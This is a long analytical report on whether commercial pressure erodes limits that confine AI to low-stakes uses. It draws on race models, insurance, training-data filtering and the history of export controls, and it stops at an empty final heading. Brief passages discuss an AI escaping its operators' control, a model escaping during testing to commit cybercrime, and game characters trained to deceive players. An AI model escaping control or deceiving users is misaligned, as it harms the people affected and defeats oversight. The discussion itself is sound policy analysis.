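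In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn found a similar pattern in a more detailed model of companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. As more companies enter the race, each devotes more of its resources to speed and less to safety. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this could explain why some companies ask for regulation, since common rules would reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

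There is some experimental evidence that people respond to rivals in this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a participant forward one step. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but increased their own risk of a setback. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. A game between two participants is very different from decision-making in a company, but the result suggests that one visible breach of a restriction could lead to others.

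The prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong model for the gravest dangers. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, considers two sides that could each build a superintelligent AI. Let q be the chance that the builder loses control of it, and suppose that losing control is d times as bad as winning is good. If the other side holds back, building is worth the risk only when q is less than 1/(1 + d), which is 10% when d is 9. Above that threshold, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, but will still build if it expects the other to build. Both sides holding back and both sides building are therefore stable outcomes. This is a "stag hunt", named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate. An agreement would therefore depend more on each side being able to check what the other is doing than on punishment.

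The example of the two companies changes in the same way if breaches create a shared danger. Suppose any breach, by one company or both, risks a scandal that would cost each company 3 on average. A company that breaks the rule alone now ends with 9.5, so it would rather obey if it trusts its rival to obey. But bad legal advice mainly hurts the client who follows it, so shared danger is a better reason to expect restraint over catastrophic uses than over the ordinary professional work that a low-stakes restriction would also exclude.

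### Customers, courts and insurers

The penalty in the example came from a regulator, but markets can impose costs too. If selling legal advice also cost each company an average of 3 in lost customers and damages, the total penalty would be 7.5, and both companies would obey without any change in the law.

How much markets encourage companies to take care depends largely on who gets hurt. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that harm a company's own customers from those that harm other people. Customers who expect a product to hurt them will pay less for it or buy elsewhere, so the seller has a reason to take care even without lawsuits. Other people can't apply this pressure because they aren't buying the product. A business that loses money because an AI agent broke its software can change supplier, but the victims of a model that escapes during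 testing and commits cybercrimes cannot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that AI companies have less incentive to prevent harm when it falls on third parties, arrives late or is hard to trace. It adds that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less careful one.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, also reviews research on reputation. Reputation can encourage companies to take care when customers cannot judge a product's safety. This effect weakens as the number of competitors grows or their products become more alike. Customers can also switch suppliers most easily under those conditions, so reputation does the least to support a use restriction when the commercial pressure to drop it is strongest.

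Competition can also favour safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a market in which one provider sells an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the system makes a mistake, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. Each agency can reduce such mistakes by collecting more data and training the system further, which lowers its costs and lets it win business from the others. Competing agencies therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider, however, may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates return only part of the benefit of its safety work.

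Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. It also concerns spending to make a use safer, rather than staying out of that use. If the agencies made their chatbots good enough to give legal advice, the reason for the ban on legal advice would disappear, and lifting it would be justified. Pressure from customers can therefore end a restriction sooner for good reasons as well as bad ones.

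*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a powerful new technology that may later turn out to have disastrous uses. Because a sector may be unable to switch back, it should wait until its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance of being stuck and the damage. In the model, companies switch too early because they bear only part of the damage, and they may start with the sectors where society has most to lose. The paper gives the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be profitable for social media companies and terrible for democracy.

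Their model supplies an economic case for a domain restriction. If the government cannot set a separate tax for each sector, it may improve welfare to ban the technology in the most harmful sectors until the risk of disaster is low enough. They also found that a faster-growing technology should usually spread more slowly, because the damage it could do grows along with its capabilities, while a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. A large value gap can thus give society a reason to keep a restriction and companies a reason to break it. Waiting looks especially useful in the model because people are assumed to learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Each year without a disaster is therefore reassuring even if a ban has kept the technology out of the most dangerous sectors.

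The economist Joshua Gans is more sceptical of advance restrictions. He found that making companies pay for harm afterwards works better in many scenarios. An advantage of liability is that a company can enter a valuable market if it is confident enough in its product to risk the damages. But as Trout points out, a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a start-up with $20 million takes a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, it creates an expected loss of $100 million for other people, but its own expected loss is only $200,000.

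Compulsory insurance could correct this, because a risky company would have to pay high premiums before anything went wrong. Insurers can also inspect their customers, require precautions and refuse cover. Trout expects little of this to happen by itself. He recommends that governments require a few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly.

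Insurers have recently become less willing to cover AI risks. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reports that the organisation that drafts standard policies for many American insurers introduced an optional exclusion that year for losses arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley introduced an exclusion that it labelled "absolute". The insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen a growing number of insurers apply to state regulators to use the new standard exclusions, one of which is for bodily injury and property damage.

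These exclusions could support a restriction to low-stakes uses, since a storytelling app rarely injures anyone, while a hospital that cannot insure an AI system may decide not to buy it. But if the savings are large enough, the hospital may accept the risk and buy the system anyway, and then no insurer will check how the hospital uses it.

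## Whether a general model can be confined to harmless work

An insurer may be willing to cover a storytelling app even though the model behind it can also draft leases and plan drug trials. According to the first premise of the argument from commercial pressure, nobody can remove those other skills without damaging the storytelling. This is true of only some pairs of uses, so whether a restriction is workable depends heavily on which uses it allows and which it forbids.

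### The narrowness dilemma

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that AI can be restricted to harmless work and still be useful. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, a page on the companion website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that important work needs general skill, and that domains narrow enough to be safe seem too narrow to matter.

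Senior people in the industry had suggested to Yudkowsky and Soares that a company could build an AI with great rhetorical skill, but no robots or laboratory, and use it only to talk politicians into banning dangerous AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that politicians would be wary of such an AI, so it would have to predict how each of them might react and find the few things to say that would win them over. An AI that can do this can think at least the thoughts that people can think, and it could apply the same abilities to other problems, including escaping its operators' control. If good arguments are enough to persuade politicians, people can present those arguments now.

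This leaves out many intermediate cases. A model that turns a campaigner's rambling notes into a clear two-page briefing is useful, and it is far less dangerous than a machine that can convince anyone of anything. Writing the briefing still requires broad knowledge of politics and of what readers find confusing, so the example supports the premise about shared capability better than it supports the claim about danger.

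Yudkowsky and Soares also compare general skill to driving, saying that nobody should be surprised when an AI trained to drive red cars drives blue ones. The comparison works because a car's colour has nothing to do with driving it. It fits a model that can write a lease for a courtroom drama, since a landlord could use the same lease. It fits other cases badly, because a system that drives red cars can't fly a helicopter or read an X-ray. Whether a restriction can be built into a model depends on whether the excluded use requires knowledge or skill that the permitted use doesn't.

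### Proofs and proteins

Another proposal would have an AI output only mathematical proofs, which a simple, trusted program would check, so nobody would have to believe anything the AI wrote. Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theorem would then stop the next developer from building a dangerous AI, and they have not heard a good answer. Some people reply that governments should forbid every AI except provers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that the protection would then come from the ban and the proofs would add nothing.

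The mathematical results of 2026 are a good test of this claim. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the AI-generated results that OpenAI released that October. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving some of the most difficult problems in computing. Another was a way to multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer steps than most experts had thought possible. These results changed mathematics but don't help prevent a disaster, so Yudkowsky and Soares have been right on this point so far.

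A machine restricted to proofs would not necessarily be harmless. A proof that someone can break a common cipher quickly may include the method for breaking it. The machine would also have skills beyond proving theorems. Many of these proofs are written in Lean so that they can be checked. Lean is also a programming language, so a model that writes long proofs in it has already learned a good deal about writing software.

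AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, is a better counterexample to the dilemma. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Establishing that shape by experiment can take months or years, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The system plainly matters, yet it can't write an email or plan to deceive anyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all this, because they say a narrow system has to "matter" by preventing other developers from destroying the world, which AlphaFold doesn't do. A company deciding whether to keep a restriction will ask how much money it is giving up. Their example relevant to that question is the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997 but had little effect on the economy, whereas ChatGPT made people expect a large effect. Two systems are too few to establish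 a rule, and AlphaFold is worth far more to science than Deep Blue was. But AlphaFold does one step of a biologist's job, and most of the wages in drug research go to people who do the other steps.

General models have begun to operate specialised programs themselves. In its announcement of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes an experiment in which Mythos 5 used a set of specialised protein-design programs without human help. It chose where on each target a drug should bind, picked and ran the programs, and recovered when they failed. It produced strong candidates for nine of the 14 targets. A narrow program can therefore be valuable and fairly safe by itself, and more valuable when a general model operates it. A rule that allowed only narrow systems would give up that added value.

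### What a game character has to know

Entertainment is one of the hardest domains to confine a general model to, because stories and games can be about anything. It looks like the easiest because its boundary seems obvious and few people get hurt in it.

Commercial pressure can push a company to build a model with general skills even if the company never leaves the permitted domain. The guards in an older video game follow a script and need to know almost nothing. A suspect whom players can question in their own words has to keep a false alibi consistent for an hour, notice when the player has spotted a hole in it, and guess whether sympathy or anger will throw the player off. A model that does this well has learned to deceive a particular person in conversation. The studio doesn't need such a character, and a scripted one would be safer, but players would probably pay more for a suspect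 who lies well.

Playing games draws on general skill too. Earlier Claude models struggled with *Pokémon FireRed* even with extra software to help, while Fable 5 finished it using only screenshots. Anthropic presents this as evidence of better vision, alongside the model's ability to rebuild a web application's source code from pictures of it. Playing the game is low-stakes, but rebuilding an application is the kind of work programmers are paid to do.

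A companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or partner, needs to know even more about people. It should remember that a user's mother is in hospital, recognize that "I'm fine" may not be true, and judge when a joke would help. The same abilities would help it sell things or defraud people. The user will also eventually ask it a medical question, such as whether the mother's new tablets are safe to take with her old ones.

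The company could block medical questions, but some users of a companion will talk about killing themselves, and a companion that can't recognise this is more dangerous than one that can. A safe companion therefore needs some of the knowledge that a low-stakes restriction would keep out. General assistants already have trouble with these conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. Anthropic largely corrected this by changing the standing instructions that the model receives in its chat product.

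### How many people confide in companions

Surveys from 2026 suggest that companions are no longer a minor use of AI. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. The Christian youth organisation Young Life found a similar share in 11 countries. Most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) describes a survey in which 27% of American adults who use the internet were significantly involved with AI companions, emotionally or socially.

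None of this proves that AI companions do harm. In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to use AI that way. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most users of companions can't have been replacing their only friend.

The surveys show that companion software, though a form of entertainment, fails the usual tests for a low-stakes use. Only the user can check a companion's advice before it takes effect, and that user may be 15 and may trust the software more than they trust a parent. Bad advice about leaving school or stopping a medicine may go unnoticed for months. Such advice may be rare, but if 10 million people each have one conversation a day and one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, that affects 100 people a day.

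A government could confine AI to entertainment but exclude AI companions, or allow them only for adults. It would then be regulating a kind of relationship and would have to decide when a character in a long-running game counts as a companion.

### Chips sold for games

Modern AI hardware came out of the games industry. To draw a scene in a game, a computer must work out the colour of millions of pixels many times a second. Each calculation is simple and most don't depend on one another, so a graphics chip does thousands at once. Much of this work is multiplying grids of numbers, as is most of the work of training and running a neural network.

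In 1999, Nvidia launched the GeForce 256 for gamers, marketing it as the first graphics processing unit. In 2007 it released CUDA, software that let programmers use its chips for calculations unrelated to graphics. Five years later, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two of Nvidia's gaming cards in under a week. AlexNet won a major competition by a wide margin, and its win led much of the field to adopt neural networks.

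According to Nvidia's annual reports, games brought in about 56% of its revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2016, and data centres about 7%. In the year that ended in January 2025, games brought in about 9% and data centres, mostly for AI, about 88%. Revenue from games roughly quadrupled over that period, but its share fell because revenue from data centres grew far faster.

Graphics chips are a clear case of shared capability, though nobody planned it. For years, gamers paid for the development of hardware whose most valuable use turned out to be AI. This was not erosion, because no rule had confined the chips to games. Nvidia's licence terms and American export controls came later. If a government had allowed fast parallel chips only in toys, it would have had to choose between slower games and a growing stock of AI hardware in people's homes.

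Japan briefly faced a choice like this in 2000. Sony launched the PlayStation 2 in March, and in April newspapers reported that the Trade Ministry had classed it as a product with possible military uses. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*, parts of the console could process high-quality images quickly, which is also necessary for guiding a missile with a camera in its nose. Exporters of such products needed a licence for any shipment worth more than $472. A console cost $376, so anyone taking two out of the country without a licence risked up to five years in prison.

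Sony already had permission to export the console to the United States and Europe, and its officials told Widescreen Review, a home-cinema magazine, that the export controls meant little more than extra paperwork. Within days the ministry relaxed them. Another report in the magazine quoted the minister, Takashi Fukaya, explaining that the console was "after all, a general-purpose product". *Loosened Controls* (Hong, 2000) gives a slightly different history, in which the ministry first controlled the console in March because of its encryption and added the concern about weapons in April.

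Fukaya's explanation is an odd reason for relaxing a control on dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. A console is hard to control because it is general-purpose, but this doesn't make its chips any worse at guiding missiles. If the ministry had no new evidence about the danger, the change was erosion by the usual test, though a small one, since the danger may have been slight from the start. Sony's spokesman had already predicted that officials would have to review the rule because competitors were catching up. In The Independent's *Sony's Trojan Horse* (2000), Sony's chief executive, Nobuyuki Idei, called the console "more than a game machine" and hoped it would connect computers, televisions and phones throughout the home.

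### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Much of a language model's ability comes from particular texts, and a developer can leave some of them out of the training data. In this respect a language model differs from a chip, which can multiply numbers for any purpose if it can multiply them for games.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology that could be relevant to weapons out of the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A program searched the training documents for technical terms from that field. For the strictest version, the researchers removed every document that contained enough of these terms, about 8% of the total in the main phase of training. For a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the suspicious documents from the last phase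 and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance on questions about the unwanted field. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology. The filtered models also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, more than ten times as much as models treated with the best existing methods after training.

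Filtering has limits. The filtered models could still use hazardous information in the text they were given, so a model with a search engine may be able to look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could make use of this by connecting a filtered model to a restricted library only for users it trusts. Filtering also seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. None of the defences in the study withstood every attack the researchers tried. The models were small and fairly weak, and the test questions were harmless stand-ins for real weapons knowledge.

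Later experiments are more relevant to low-stakes restrictions because they tried to remove knowledge of medicine, a profession that such restrictions would exclude. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to preserve their knowledge of biology while removing medicine. They hid individual medical words and phrases rather than dropping whole documents, so a news story about a war could stay in the training data without its paragraph about an infectious disease.

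The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Dropping whole documents was less effective, equivalent to reducing computing power by a factor of only about 30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, and one wrongly stated that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. They did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other sciences or the humanities. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for using the method on much larger models.

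The main alternative is unlearning, which means adjusting a finished model so that it handles a subject badly. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared unlearning with filtering and with their own method, which at regular intervals during training pushes the model away from predicting a sample of the medical documents that the filter removed. The table gives results for their largest models, with about a billion parameters. The first three columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered model at assigning probability to correct answers. The last shows how many tokens of further medical training each model needed to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one.

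| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering words | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 million |

Unlearning appeared to remove the most medical knowledge, but that knowledge came back almost as fast as it did after filtering alone. Unlearning also did the most damage to biology. The effects of suppression during training lasted about 20 times as long as those of filtering, and suppression reduced knowledge of biology only about a seventh as much as knowledge of medicine. Every method harmed biology, which is closely related to medicine, far more than it harmed general subjects.

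Even the best figure in the last column, two million tokens, is only about 0.01% of the model's original training data. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 300 million tokens, but the two studies measured different things, which may explain the gap. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and common vocabulary, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of specialised facts.

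These experiments show that the first premise is too strong as a general claim, because a developer can remove at least some of a profession's knowledge from a small model and keep most of its other knowledge. The method should work best for subjects with their own vocabulary, such as medicine or virology. It is much less promising for persuasion or planning, which appear in nearly every novel, or for drafting contracts, which requires little more than clear English and some law.

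Leaving medicine out of the training data is also harder to undo than adding a filter to the product, so a company that hopes to sell to hospitals one day has little reason to leave medicine out.

### Predicting the shell of a virus

Leaving out a subject helps less if a model can work out the missing answers from what it knows about related subjects. Anthropic tested something close to this with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies. Such therapies often use a harmless virus to carry DNA into a patient's cells. Dyno supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of the protein that forms the virus's outer shell, each with a short insertion. The models estimated how likely each variant was to still assemble into a working shell. They got no examples with known answers and could submit their predictions only once.

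In one version of the test, the models had no specialised software and had to rely on reasoning and their knowledge of biology. Mythos 5 had the best median score of the models tested. Anthropic says in its public announcement that its models beat "sophisticated models dedicated to protein tasks" even though it did not explicitly train them for this task.

The technical report's claims are more modest. It compared the Claude models with a simple application of one protein model, ESM-2, and not with people. A specialist might have got better results from ESM-2 by adapting it to this virus. The virus's identity was also available to the Claude models, and their training data presumably included a good deal about how such viruses assemble, so the result doesn't show that they could have made the predictions without any knowledge of virology. Whether a shell will form is one of the simplest properties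 to predict, and predicting it doesn't amount to designing a dangerous virus.

Still, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a general model's knowledge of biology and remove the dangerous part, because the model needed no separate training for this skill and the knowledge behind it is useful for curing inherited diseases. Anthropic took the result as a reason to worry about misuse, and for now it has Fable 5 pass most biology and chemistry questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company admits that this restriction is broader than it would like. The restriction also blocks less than it seems to, because Opus 4.8, like every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6, had beaten the same protein model.

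## Export controls and rival suppliers

If Fable 5 passes a biologist's question to an older model, the biologist can try another company's model. According to the third premise of the argument from commercial pressure, the availability of rival models defeats a restriction. Governments have faced this problem for decades with export controls, which stop companies from selling certain goods abroad even when foreign competitors are free to sell something similar.

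Most export controls are access restrictions, since they depend on who and where the buyer is, but many also limit what the buyer may do with the product. A government decides which sales to permit and doesn't normally take a share of them.

### How an export licence works

An American exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, which describes dual-use products by type and performance. It checks whether the entry for its product requires a licence for the buyer's country. It also has to consider the buyer and the purpose, because a machine that can be sold to a car factory without a licence may need one for a missile factory. If it needs a licence, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, which consults other departments. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions such as a limit on quantity or a ban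 on resale.

Many products also qualify for a licence exception, which lets an exporter ship without applying for a licence if the sale meets published conditions. Governments often relax a control by widening an exception, so a product can stay on the control list even when hardly anyone needs a licence for it. The same powers cover software, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

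The State Department administers a stricter law for weapons. Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau describe the difference in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005). An arms exporter needs a separate licence for each sale, naming the product and the final customer. A manufacturer that sells through dealers may not know the final customer, and approval can take months. Officials also block sales they consider unwise, even if the buyer can get the same equipment elsewhere.

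Under the principle of foreign availability, a dual-use product sold freely abroad should not stay controlled at home. The US Commerce Department asks whether a foreign product is of comparable quality, whether buyers in the controlled country can get it, and whether there is enough of it to make the American control ineffective. If all three are true, the department should normally drop the licence requirement, although the president can keep it on security grounds while diplomats try to persuade the supplier's country to impose a similar control.

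Suppose an American company needs a licence to sell a precision lathe to India, and a Swiss company sells an equally good one without a licence. The American company can show the Commerce Department the Swiss catalogue and proof of deliveries. Its lost order, otherwise only a private grievance, then becomes evidence in a legal case for ending the control.

This kind of relaxation is hard to classify. The lathe is still as useful for making missile parts, and nobody has found a better safeguard. But the control was meant to keep such lathes away from Indian missile makers, and if they have Swiss ones, it no longer does that and dropping it is justified. If the Swiss lathe is less accurate or takes two years to arrive, the control still does some good, and dropping it to recover lost sales is erosion. The classification therefore depends largely on how good the rival product is, and the companies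 losing sales have the strongest reason to praise it.

### Encryption for export

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and an eavesdropper without a better method has to try every possible key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. Breaking a 40-bit key took 3.5 hours in January 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. At the same speed, a 56-bit key, which has 65,536 times as many values, would have taken about 26 years.

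For most of the Cold War, the US government treated nearly all encryption as a weapon. It made its first concession to the computer industry in 1992, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Commerce Department made a deal with the software company RSA Data Security. Exporters would get quick approval for products that used approved methods and keys of no more than 40 bits. Diffie and Landau doubt that either side was happy with the deal. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month, so the encryption was too weak to protect a company's product plans. But NSA equipment had to select messages for recording within a fraction of a second, so even weak encryption would have caused the agency trouble if enough people used it.

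No law limited encryption inside the United States, but the export rules weakened it there because a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Selling a second, stronger version at home would have cost money and shown foreign customers that theirs was inferior, so many companies sold the exportable version to everyone. Diffie and Landau argue that the government came to use the controls at least as much for their effect at home as abroad. This domestic effect made the controls more powerful, but it also gave American businesses and privacy groups a reason to fight them.

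The Clinton administration then tried to use export licences to promote strong encryption that the police could still decrypt. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for which two government agencies would hold the keys, but industry objected strongly. Late in 1996 the administration moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could now export products with keys of any length if they included key recovery, in which a third party keeps a spare key that officials can obtain. They could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they promised to develop a key-recovery version within two years.

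Moving encryption to the dual-use list should have allowed companies to argue against controls on the grounds that comparable products were available abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that the administration specifically ruled this out. President Clinton wrote in his order that exports could harm national security even where such products existed, and that the government could not debate the facts in public without revealing secrets. Companies that lost sales had no legal claim and had to put pressure on politicians instead.

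In May 1997 the Commerce Department agreed to approve encryption products designed for financial transactions, with keys of any length, after a single review. In 1998 the administration let companies export 56-bit products to all but a few countries without promising key recovery. It also extended the favourable treatment of banks to insurers, health organisations and, with some limits, online shops. That July the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, broke a 56-bit key with a machine that had cost less than $250,000, so 56-bit products stopped being secure at about the time the government released them for export.

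In September 1999 the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any strength to non-government customers, except in seven countries that it accused of supporting terrorism. Retail products could also go to government customers. The administration still required a technical review before export and, for stronger products, reports afterwards. Companies and privacy groups criticised the draft rules, and the final version of January 2000 was less restrictive.

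### Why the encryption controls gave way

The evidence of rival supply was good but incomplete. A 1997 survey found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries, and in June 1999 researchers at George Washington University found over 800 from 35 countries. At least 167 of those used strong encryption. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of the controls admitted that strong foreign products existed but said that few people used them. They had a point, because a list of products doesn't show how many people use each one, and most people used whatever came with their American software. The Economic Strategy Institute forecast in 1998 that the controls would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. The wide range shows the forecast's uncertainty, and the estimate included indirect losses such as slower growth in online trade.

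Rival supply also came from people who gave their software away. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free email-encryption program called PGP, with keys much longer than the export rules allowed. A grand jury investigated him for over a year before the government dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The government did not try to stop the book, presumably because it expected to lose in court.

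The legal threat to the controls is a poor explanation for the government's decision to let Microsoft or Netscape sell finished programs to foreign customers. In May 1999, four months before the September announcement, a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing rules violated the freedom of speech of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. The final rules did loosen the treatment of source code, but the ruling concerned source code as a form of expression. Other courts had also ruled for the government, and the appeals court soon agreed to rehear Bernstein's case.

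The security agencies had changed their position too. The FBI and the NSA had hoped that products with key recovery would replace those without it, but few customers wanted encryption to which someone else held a key. The administration planned an FBI technical centre to help police deal with encrypted evidence by other means. The Defense Department relied more and more on commercial software and needed it to be secure. Its deputy secretary, John Hamre, publicly supported the 1999 changes. The agencies kept the reviews, from which they learned in advance how new products worked.

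Commerce probably mattered most. Banks were the first customers to get strong encryption, followed by insurers and online shops, mostly before the appeals court ruled. The court cases and the agencies' change of mind help explain why the administration gave up almost everything in 1999 instead of making another small concession.

This was mostly a justified relaxation rather than erosion, even though companies had pressed for it to make money. Criminals could still use encryption to hide from the police, but the controls no longer stopped determined criminals from downloading strong encryption. The controls also left ordinary people with weak protection for their bank details.

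The controls did damage long after they ended. Many websites still supported the old "export-grade" keys so that old browsers could connect. In 2015, fifteen years after the government stopped requiring weak encryption, researchers revealed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker positioned between a browser and a website exploit this. The attacker could ask the website to use export-grade encryption, and some modern browsers would accept it without warning the user. With FREAK, the attacker could then break the website's 512-bit public key (a different kind of key from the 40-bit ones) in several hours, using about $100 of rented computing, and read or alter what the two sides sent. The researchers who found Logjam estimated that it affected 8.4% of the million most popular websites.

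### Limits that follow the market

With computers, the government kept the restriction but repeatedly raised the speed at which it applied. The restriction was meant to stop China, Russia and other countries from using fast American computers to design nuclear weapons or break codes. The Clinton administration began loosening the limits in 1994. From 1996, an exporter needed a licence to sell a computer to civilian buyers in those countries if it could perform more than 7,000 million operations a second, by the government's standard measure. By 2002 the limit was 190,000 million.

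That is a 27-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every 15 months. Computers were improving almost as fast, so a buyer in 2002 needed a licence for much the same class of machine as in 1996. Without the increases, the rule would soon have covered ordinary office equipment. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as one the US government had classified as a weapon.

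But the calculations needed to design a bomb had not become harder, so a computer that was fast enough for them in 1996 was still fast enough in 2002. By then, a Chinese weapons laboratory could buy it without a licence. A limit that rises with the market can preserve a country's lead over its rivals, but it can't keep any particular ability from them for long. Congress had required the president to assess foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security before each increase. GAO found in 2002 that the justification for the latest increase focused on availability and did not fully address the other two.

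The government eventually wrote this approach into its rules for satellite photographs. The 1994 policy that opened the market to American companies let officials limit how much detail the companies could sell. For years most customers could buy only images in which each pixel covered a square of ground at least 50 centimetres wide. In 2014, as foreign competitors improved, officials agreed to lower the limit to 25 centimetres.

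A 2020 rule then sorted satellites by who else was already selling similar pictures. If foreign companies sell substantially the same pictures, the American company faces only minimal conditions. If only other American companies sell them, it faces more. A satellite with a new ability may face extra conditions for up to three years. The conditions on an American company therefore loosen automatically when a foreign competitor starts selling comparable pictures.

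Officials still have to decide what counts as available from foreign suppliers. A 1996 law bars American companies from selling more detailed satellite pictures of Israel than foreign companies sell. Officials set the limit at 2 metres and kept it there until 2020, when they lowered it to 40 centimetres, although European companies had been selling more detailed pictures than the 2-metre limit allowed for years. Some of the people pressing for the change were archaeologists who wanted to see damage to ancient sites. They were right that sharper pictures were already on sale, but they had little money or influence.

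### Satellites that stayed on the arms list

Commercial satellites are the best counterexample to the premise about rival suppliers. In 1995 and 1996, two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed. The manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped investigate, and critics in Congress said the companies' advice could also improve China's missiles. Congress responded with a law that moved communications satellites from the Commerce Department's dual-use list back to the State Department's arms list from March 1999.

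The manufacturers then needed individual licences even to discuss technical details with customers in friendly countries. By one widely quoted industry estimate, the American share of satellite exports fell from about three-quarters in 1995 to about a quarter in 2005. The new rules can't explain the whole decline, because that period began four years before they took effect and included a crash in the telecommunications industry. But competitors did take advantage of the rules. A European company, now Thales Alenia Space, advertised satellites with no American parts that needed an arms licence, and Chinese rockets launched several of them.

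Despite the value gap and the rival suppliers, the satellites stayed on the arms list for about fourteen years. One reason is that Congress had put them there by statute, so the Commerce and State departments couldn't move them back. The companies had to persuade a majority of both houses instead of a few officials. The companies also couldn't appeal to foreign availability, because the arms law doesn't provide for it.

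American satellite makers had little to offer politicians. The world bought roughly twenty large commercial communications satellites a year, and the biggest American manufacturers could rely on military contracts. A member of Congress who voted to relax the export rule would please a few companies and risk being accused of helping China build missiles. The encryption controls, by contrast, annoyed almost every bank and software company in the country.

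In 2012 the Defense and State departments reported that most communications satellites could safely return to the dual-use list. In January 2013 Congress gave the president the power to move them, and the new rules took effect the following year. The change gave companies back their customers in friendly countries, but the law kept the ban on sending satellites to China, including for launch. Because that ban addressed the original danger, the change is closer to justified relaxation than to erosion. A long delay gave officials time to work out which restrictions addressed that danger and which did not.

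### AI chips designed to fit the rules

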